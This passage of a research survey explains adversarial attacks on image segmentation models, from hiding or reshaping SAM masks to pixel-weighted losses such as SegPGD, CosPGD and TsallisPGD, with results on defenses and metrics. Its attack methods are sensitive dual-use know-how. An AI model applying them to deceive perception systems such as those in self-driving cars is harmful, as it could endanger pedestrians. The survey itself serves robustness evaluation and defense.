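The last column is an analogy and not part of the paper's scheme. Relabeling a sidewalk as road has no counterpart in face recognition, but it could send a self-driving car towards pedestrians.

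Merging objects is another goal with no equivalent in face recognition. *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) attacks models that receive a worked example, such as a photograph with its segmentation, and then do the same task on a new photograph. The models output a picture in which colors stand for labels or separate objects. One attack hides every object by pushing its color towards the background color. Another merges separate objects by pushing their colors towards their average.

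### Masks without names

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023, takes a photograph and a prompt, such as a point on a dog, and returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object at that point. The mask has no label such as "dog", so an attacker can't replace the label with another.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*, compared removing a mask to an untargeted attack and producing a chosen mask to a targeted one. SAM computes a score $s_i$ for each pixel and includes the pixel in the mask if the score is positive. To remove the mask, they minimized

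$$\sum_i \left( \max(s_i, -10) + 10 \right)^2$$

A pixel with a score of 5 adds 225 to this loss, while a pixel at −10 or below adds nothing. Background pixels normally score about −10, so the software stops trying to lower a pixel's score once it reaches that level.

A ten-step attack with a budget of 8 and full access to the model reduced the average overlap between the old and new masks from 1 to 0.05. A single step reduced it only to 0.48. Without the threshold, the ten-step attack reduced it to 0.16, because the loss then also pulled pixels below −10 back up.

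The attacker may not know where the user will click. Noise computed for one point left an overlap of 0.42 when the user chose a different point. When Zhang and colleagues computed the noise for 100 points at once, the overlap fell to 0.12, and with 400 points it fell to 0.10.

They also managed to produce chosen masks:

- They enlarged a mask until it covered the whole photograph.
- They copied a mask to another place, moved it or flipped it.
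- They replaced the mask of a dog with a circle or a square.
- They replaced the mask of a dog with that of a cow from another photograph.

Moving a mask was harder than copying it, because the original also had to disappear. An attempt to replace a dog's mask with that of a person's legs in the same photograph left part of the dog's mask in place. The only evidence for all these chosen masks is example pictures, so it isn't clear how often the attacks would succeed.

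Overlap with the old mask would be a poor measure for attacks that move or copy a mask. A mask that moves to an entirely new place has an overlap of 0 with the old one, the same as a mask that vanishes. If the attack keeps the original and adds a copy of equal size, the overlap is 0.5.

The comparison with untargeted and targeted attacks works for whole masks but not for single pixels. A pixel is either in the mask or outside it, so the only wrong answer for a pixel of the dog is "outside". A whole mask can be wrong in many ways, including by being empty.

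Impersonation is a much weaker concept here than in face recognition. SAM outputs masks without labeling the objects in them, so a cow-shaped mask on a photograph of a dog doesn't mean that SAM classified the dog as a cow. A separate classifier applied to the masked area might still recognize the dog.

In *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023) made SAM produce masks of their choosing without access to the attacked model or the prompt. They altered a photograph so that SAM's image encoder, which processes the image before the prompt is used, would produce features like those of a target photograph. To help the attack transfer to other models, they also made these features dominate when they mixed the altered photograph with random natural images.

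SAM2 extended SAM to video and stores information about objects from earlier frames. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) found that attacks on SAM work less well on SAM2, partly because consecutive frames share information. It presented a single noise pattern, used across many frames and prompts, that disrupts both the current frame and its consistency with the next.

Removing a mask may also be easier than reshaping it in video. In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025), a backdoor made objects disappear in 93.0% of cases with point prompts but deformed their masks as intended in only 42.0%. The attacker had influenced training, so the gap could differ for attacks on a finished model.

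### When the prompt is a name

SAM3 brings names back. A user can type a phrase such as "red car", and the model marks every matching object in the picture. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, explain that SAM3 computes a score for each possible object and another for whether the named concept is present at all. It multiplies the two:

$$s_i = q_i \cdot p$$

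where $q_i$ is the probability for candidate $i$ and $p$ the probability that the concept is present. In their tests, SAM3 kept a candidate if the product exceeded 0.5. A car with a probability of 0.9 therefore disappears if the presence probability falls to 0.5, because the product is only 0.45.

Wang and colleagues computed one noise pattern on 100 images and tested it on samples from five collections. With a budget of 8, the pattern reduced mask average precision, a measure of how completely and accurately the model marks objects, from 59.4 to 18.7 out of 100. This was a modest improvement over the best earlier attack in the comparison, which reduced precision to 21.8. An attack adapted from the original SAM had no effect (59.5). Changing the budget made a much larger difference, with precision at 56.7 for a budget of 4 and 5.8 for a budget of 16.

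Lowering the presence probability alone hardly worked in practice, although it should be enough to hide everything. Precision stayed at 57.3 when the probability part of the loss targeted only presence, fell to 37.4 when it targeted only the candidates, and fell to 18.7 when it targeted both.

The noise also lowered precision on the newer SAM3.1 from 45.8 to 13.7, even though Wang and colleagues computed the noise using a different model. This transfer is fairly easy because SAM3.1 and that model handle text prompts in the same way.

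None of the defenses worked well. Asking for the same object in several phrasings lowered precision on unaltered images to 16.6, below the precision under the attack itself. Retraining the last part of the model preserved normal performance, but the original noise still lowered precision to 20.8. New noise computed against the retrained model lowered it only to 32.3, so the search for that noise must have gone badly, and the 32.3 is little evidence of how well the defense works.

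In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make one noise pattern that hides objects whether the user types a phrase, clicks a point or draws a box. At each stage, their software searches for the prompts that are hardest to defeat, for example by rewording a phrase or enlarging a box, and computes the noise against those prompts. The noise lowers the presence score and the candidate scores together.

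With text prompts on video, the attack reduced SAM3's mIoU from 68.5% to 0% and SAM3.1's from 68.7% to 1.3%. Box prompts were harder to defeat because the noise has to hide an object whose position the box already gives the model. On a different set of videos, SAM3's mIoU with box prompts fell from 88.3% to 39.6%.

Both SAM3 studies test only hiding. The closest thing to impersonation would be making the model find something that isn't there, such as a pedestrian on an empty road, which Wang and colleagues describe as a separate threat and leave out. Only a direct test could settle whether this is harder than hiding. The product of the two probabilities suggests that it is, because the presence probability and the candidate's own probability must both be above 0.5 for their product to exceed 0.5, whereas lowering either one far enough hides an object. But by the same reasoning, attacking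 presence alone should have worked, and it didn't.

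## Segmentation: making as many pixels wrong as possible

An attacker who only wants to ruin a segmentation can accept any wrong label at any pixel. This untargeted goal is the closest counterpart to dodging.

Early results suggested that segmentation models resist such attacks fairly well. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie and colleagues, 2017) attacked all the pixels of an image jointly and found that the altered images transferred poorly between networks. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2018) compared architectures and found that altered images also lost much of their effect at a different scale. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues write in *TsallisPGD* (2026) that the attacks in this early work used their steps badly, which led researchers to believe mistakenly that segmentation models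 were robust.

### Effort wasted on pixels that are already wrong

The obvious loss for this goal is the cross-entropy on the true label, summed over all pixels. Suppose an image has four pixels and the model chooses between two labels for each. It gives the true labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.01, so the first two pixels are right and the last two are wrong. Their losses are 0.11, 0.51, 2.30 and 4.61. The two pixels that are already wrong account for 92% of the total.

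Lowering the last probability from 0.01 to 0.001 would add 2.30 to the total without changing any label. Lowering the second from 0.60 to 0.30 would make another pixel wrong but add only 0.69. Maximizing the total therefore favors the first change over the second.

In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) observed that pixels that were already wrong made up most of the loss throughout attacks on PSPNet, a convolutional segmentation network. A rising loss is therefore poor evidence of progress, so they tracked the share of wrong pixels instead.

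### Reweighting the pixels

Their attack, SegPGD, repeats three operations at every step:

1. It runs the model on the current image and sorts the pixels into right ones, $R$, and wrong ones, $W$.
2. It adds up the losses with a different weight for each group.
3. It takes an ordinary PGD step on the weighted loss and clips the result to the budget.

With $N$ pixels, $T$ steps in total and $J_i$ as the loss at pixel $i$, the weighted loss at step $t$ is

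$$L_t = \frac{1-\lambda_t}{N}\sum_{i \in R} J_i + \frac{\lambda_t}{N}\sum_{i \in W} J_i, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

In a ten-step attack, $\lambda_t$ is 0 at the first step, 0.25 at the sixth and 0.45 at the last. The attack therefore targets only correctly classified pixels at first, and by the end it weights correctly classified and misclassified pixels almost equally.

If the loss ignores wrong pixels throughout the attack, they can become right again after a few steps. According to Gu and colleagues, the attack by Xie and colleagues took roughly this approach. Gu and colleagues report that their schedule worked better than a constant weight of zero for these pixels.

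CosPGD, which Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper published in 2024, needs no schedule. It weights each pixel by how well the model's prediction agrees with the true label. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) gives the weight as the cosine similarity between two vectors: the predicted probabilities $p_i$, and a vector with a one at the true label $y_i$ and zeros elsewhere. This simplifies to

$$w_i = \frac{p_{i,y_i}}{\lVert p_i \rVert_2}$$

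A pixel's weight is close to 1 when the prediction is confident and correct, and close to 0 when it is confident and wrong. If a misclassified pixel starts to move back toward the correct class, its weight rises and the attack targets it again.

The next table applies these weights to the four pixels above. Each number is the absolute slope of the loss with respect to the true label's score, which measures how strongly the pixel influences the step. The CosPGD column treats the weights as constant within a step.

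| Probability of the true label | Summed cross-entropy | SegPGD, first of ten steps | SegPGD, last step | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (right) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 (right) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 (wrong) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 (wrong) | 0.99 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Share from right pixels | 21% | 100% | 24% | 80% |

### Limited losses and an ensemble

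*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2024) replaces the loss itself, and Matyasko and colleagues describe two of the replacements. Masked cross-entropy leaves out pixels that are already wrong. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, cannot exceed 0.69 for a single pixel. In the example, lowering the last probability from 0.01 to 0.001 raises this loss by only 0.02, while lowering the second from 0.60 to 0.30 raises it by 0.18. Maximizing this loss now favors the change that makes another pixel wrong.

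Croce and colleagues also combined several attacks into an ensemble, SEA, because attacks with different losses succeed on different images and pixels. Matyasko and colleagues used SEA to combine several versions of their own attack against a defended network, with a budget of 12. The combination reduced the mIoU to 7.3%, compared with 10.2% for the best single version. An ensemble takes more computing time because the evaluator has to run every attack in it.

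### Choosing pixels by confidence

Two attacks from 2026 pay closer attention to how sure the model is of each pixel. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, start with pixels that the model labels correctly but with a confidence below 0.8. These often lie near the edges of objects. Their attack, EroSeg, then raises the limit at each step $t$:

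$$\tau_t = 1 - 0.2\,e^{-0.8t}$$

The limit is 0.91 after one step and 0.996 after five, so the attack soon includes nearly all the correct pixels. Song and colleagues expect the damage to spread from uncertain pixels to their more stable neighbors, since a segmentation model uses a pixel's surroundings to label it. EroSeg also gives objects a weight of 0.7 and the background 0.3. In their tests on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes and a background class, ten steps with a budget of 8 reduced the mIoU of two undefended networks to below 3%. EroSeg did better than PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD at every step count they tried, from 3 to 50.

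TsallisPGD, by Matyasko and colleagues, replaces the cross-entropy with

$$L_q(p) = \frac{1 - p^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the true label. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^{1-q}$. At $q = -2$, the four pixels in the example get weights of 0.73, 0.22, 0.001 and 0.000001, so the wrong ones hardly count. As $q$ approaches 1, all the weights approach 1 and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. The attack moves $q$ steadily from −2 to 1. It concentrates first on pixels with a probability of about 0.75, and then on less and less certain ones.

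After their first steps, EroSeg therefore moves towards pixels classified with higher confidence, while TsallisPGD moves towards those classified with lower confidence. Neither team tested the other's attack, so it isn't clear which order is better.

Matyasko and colleagues compared six losses, using 300 steps and the same method of adjusting the step size for each. The table gives the mIoU for two defended networks. DDC-AT is a form of adversarial training designed for segmentation, and UPerNet is a newer network with a more effective defense.

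| Loss | PSPNet with DDC-AT, Cityscapes, budget 1 | UPerNet, VOC, budget 8 | UPerNet, VOC, budget 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.7% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Summed cross-entropy | 6.4% | 45.8% | 23.2% |
| SegPGD | 5.8% | 39.1% | 11.6% |
| CosPGD | 1.5% | 40.1% | 12.6% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1.8% | 41.5% | 15.2% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1.6% | 40.4% | 10.1% |
| TsallisPGD | 2.1% | 39.0% | 9.7% |

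TsallisPGD had the best average rank over 21 combinations of network, dataset and budget, but on UPerNet it beat the next best loss by less than half a point. Replacing summed cross-entropy mattered far more than the choice among the newer losses, at least with this many steps.

### How a weak attack makes a model look robust

The mIoU under an attack is an upper bound on the model's worst-case mIoU within the budget. If the attack searches poorly, the score stays high and the model looks robust, even though a better attack with the same budget would ruin the segmentation.

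*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* lists results from earlier papers for PSPNet under three attacks, each with ten steps and a budget of 8. The basic iterative method is Kurakin and colleagues' iterated attack with summed cross-entropy.

| Training of PSPNet | No attack | Basic iterative method | SegPGD | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 76.90% | 4.14% | 1.88% | 0.13% |
| Standard adversarial training | 74.78% | 20.67% | 20.59% | 17.05% |
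| DDC-AT | 75.98% | 26.90% | 25.40% | 23.04% |

For the model with standard adversarial training, SegPGD improved on the basic method by only 0.08 points, while CosPGD improved on it by 3.62. SegPGD did less damage than the basic method to average per-class accuracy, leaving it at 43.13% rather than 40.05%. Ten steps may be too few to show what the attacks can do.

The same collection lists an mIoU of 79.47% for a defended UPerNet under a version of SegPGD, higher than the model's 75.20% without any attack. The mIoU and accuracy columns were probably swapped, because the neighboring accuracy of 48.60% would be a plausible mIoU.

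Gu and colleagues ran plain PGD against defended PSPNets on Cityscapes for up to 100 steps, always with a budget of 8. The number in each name is the number of attack steps used in training.

| Adversarial training | No attack | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 3 steps | 71.28% | 28.79% | 17.3% | 9.29% | 3.95% |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 71.01% | 33.52% | 25.23% | 19.22% | 13.04% |
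| PGD, 7 steps | 69.85% | 26.00% | 24.75% | 23.86% | 22.8% |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 70.21% | 27.13% | 25.56% | 24.29% | 23.13% |

In a ten-step test, the model trained with three PGD steps scores higher than the one trained with seven. After 100 steps, the three-step model has almost completely failed, while the seven-step model has lost only another 3 points. The ten-step test therefore overstates both scores and ranks the models in the wrong order.

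More steps and a better loss can outweigh a much smaller budget. Gu and colleagues also attacked a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT, and 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 8 lowered its mIoU on Cityscapes to 12.97%. Matyasko and colleagues attacked a PSPNet with the same kind of training, and 300 steps of CosPGD with a budget of only 1 lowered its mIoU to 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the two teams evaluated the images differently, and their scores without an attack were 71.86% and 64.7%. But the defense clearly offers much less protection than it appeared to in the first test.

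### A benchmark of 76 models

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* also tested 76 segmentation models and scored each by its lowest mIoU under 20-step PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD attacks. Nearly all the models failed completely with a budget of 8, so this test hardly distinguishes between them. When the attack instead limited the Euclidean length of the change, models with better accuracy on unaltered images also tended to be more robust.

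Mask2Former, a transformer, seemed slightly more robust than the other models under PGD. The researchers could not run SegPGD or CosPGD on it without substantial changes, because it doesn't provide a separate loss for each pixel. When they repeated PGD with 40 steps and a budget of only 2, Mask2Former's mIoU fell to 0.35%, below the 3.8% of a small SegFormer. They concluded that Mask2Former was harder to attack rather than more robust.

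The benchmark paper considers 20 attack steps enough, especially for comparing models. Gu and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt this for defended models. Their PSPNet trained with three PGD steps lost more than three quarters of its remaining mIoU when the attack went from 20 to 100 steps.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training for segmentation usually splits each batch of training images in two, attacks one half, and trains the network on both the attacked and the unmodified images. Each attack step needs its own gradient calculation, so the amount of computation rises quickly with the number of steps. Gu and colleagues hoped that SegPGD, which makes more pixels wrong in the same number of steps, would give better protection for the same amount of computation.

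Training with three steps of SegPGD instead of PGD raised the mIoU on Cityscapes under a 100-step PGD attack from 3.95% to 13.04%. With seven steps, SegPGD improved the result by only 0.3 points on Cityscapes and 2.3 on VOC. The number of training steps therefore mattered much more on Cityscapes than the choice of attack.

Song and colleagues could not reproduce the advantage of SegPGD with seven steps. In their test of PSPNet on Cityscapes, training with SegPGD gave an mIoU of 15.98% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 20.70% for plain PGD and 21.39% for EroSeg, the best result. But they tested the trained models only with Carlini and Wagner's attack and with 10 or 20 steps of PGD. They list a value of 0.001 that is probably the step size. If so, even 20 steps could move a pixel value by only about 5 of the permitted 8, apart from any random start. The improvement may disappear under 100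 steps of a stronger attack.

Training on one kind of attack may also give little protection against another. Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing*, used a genetic algorithm to find combinations of image transformations that reduced the mIoU of DeepLabV3, another convolutional network, to 6.4% on Cityscapes. Models trained on gradient attacks scored at most 10% on the transformed images, while the model trained on those images scored up to 68% against gradient attacks.

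These changes were much larger than those in the other studies. Mzoughi and colleagues set a minimum image quality that permits a root mean square change of about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, whereas a budget of 8 limits it to 8. Their results are therefore not comparable with the scores above.

### Transfer to other networks

The attacks that do the most damage with full access to a model do not transfer best to other models. Park, Park and Shin (2025), in *FSPGD*, computed image changes on a PSPNet built on ResNet-50, in 20 steps with a budget of 8, then tested them on other networks. In the table, DeepLabV3 uses the deeper ResNet-101, and DI is the method that randomly transforms the image before each gradient calculation.

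| Attack | PSPNet (surrogate), VOC | DeepLabV3, VOC | SegFormer, Cityscapes | Mask2Former, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 82.9% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| PGD | 7.7% | 59.4% | 48.9% | 59.7% |
| SegPGD | 5.4% | 59.0% | 49.8% | 60.4% |
| CosPGD | 1.8% | 64.4% | 50.3% | 60.5% |
| DI | 6.4% | 35.3% | 52.1% | 54.8% |
| FSPGD | 3.4% | 16.8% | 41.3% | 47.3% |

CosPGD was the strongest of these attacks on the surrogate but the weakest on DeepLabV3. It probably fits the surrogate's labels too closely, as iterated attacks on image classifiers do.

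FSPGD attacks the features in the middle of the network without using the labels. One part of its loss makes the features at each location differ from those of the unaltered image. The other part finds locations that had similar features before the attack, such as those on two cars in a street, and makes those features less alike. The attack begins with the second part and gradually shifts to the first. Park and colleagues argue that ordinary attacks repeat nearly the same change on every object of a class, and that this lack of variety limits transfer to other models.

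Attacks still transferred fairly weakly to transformers. SegFormer and Mask2Former kept about two thirds of their original mIoU even under FSPGD. Adversarially trained networks resisted transferred images even better, losing less than 10 points to FSPGD in 12 of 16 tests. An attacker without access to the model would therefore do far less damage than in the white-box tests.

Park and colleagues also used FSPGD for adversarial training. When tested on FSPGD images made using other networks, a PSPNet trained this way had an mIoU of about 53%, compared with 19% to 28% after training with other attacks. This test doesn't show whether the trained model would withstand an attacker with full access to it.

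### What the average hides

The mIoU gives every class the same weight, no matter how dangerous its errors are. Suppose a model distinguishes the 19 classes of Cityscapes and has an intersection over union (IoU) of 75% for each. An attack that erases every pedestrian and changes almost nothing else lowers the mIoU only to about 71%. An attack that reduces the IoU of the other 18 classes to zero but leaves the pedestrians alone lowers it to 3.9%.

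The second score is almost the same as the 3.95% that Gu and colleagues measured for their weakest defended PSPNet. A model with such a score could still find most pedestrians, or it could find none. The score also doesn't distinguish between labeling a car as a truck and labeling a pedestrian as road, although the second error is far more likely to kill someone.

Pixel accuracy has the opposite bias and favors classes that cover large areas. With a budget of 8, TsallisPGD left UPerNet with a pixel accuracy of 72.8% on VOC but an mIoU of 39.0%. Much of each photograph is background, so a model can miss many objects and still label most pixels correctly.

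An attack can exploit the way mIoU averages over classes. Song and colleagues found that attacking only the objects lowered the mIoU more than attacking every pixel. They attribute this to how much the model's predictions depend on objects and their edges. But 20 of the 21 classes in VOC are objects, so damage to objects also counts for more in the average.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* uses only mIoU in its main analysis because models with a high mIoU also tend to score well on pixel accuracy and average accuracy per class. This is reasonable for comparing models in general, but none of the three metrics is a good measure of harm, since all of them can stay high while a model misses one small class entirely.

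A very low mIoU may make an attack less dangerous, because widespread errors are easy to detect. If the model suddenly labels most of the road as sky or building, a self-driving car could detect the problem by comparing the segmentation with the previous frame or with another sensor, and then slow down. An attack that hides one pedestrian and preserves the rest of the scene would be much harder to detect this way. Safety tests should therefore measure how many pedestrians the model misses entirely and how often the system detects an error.
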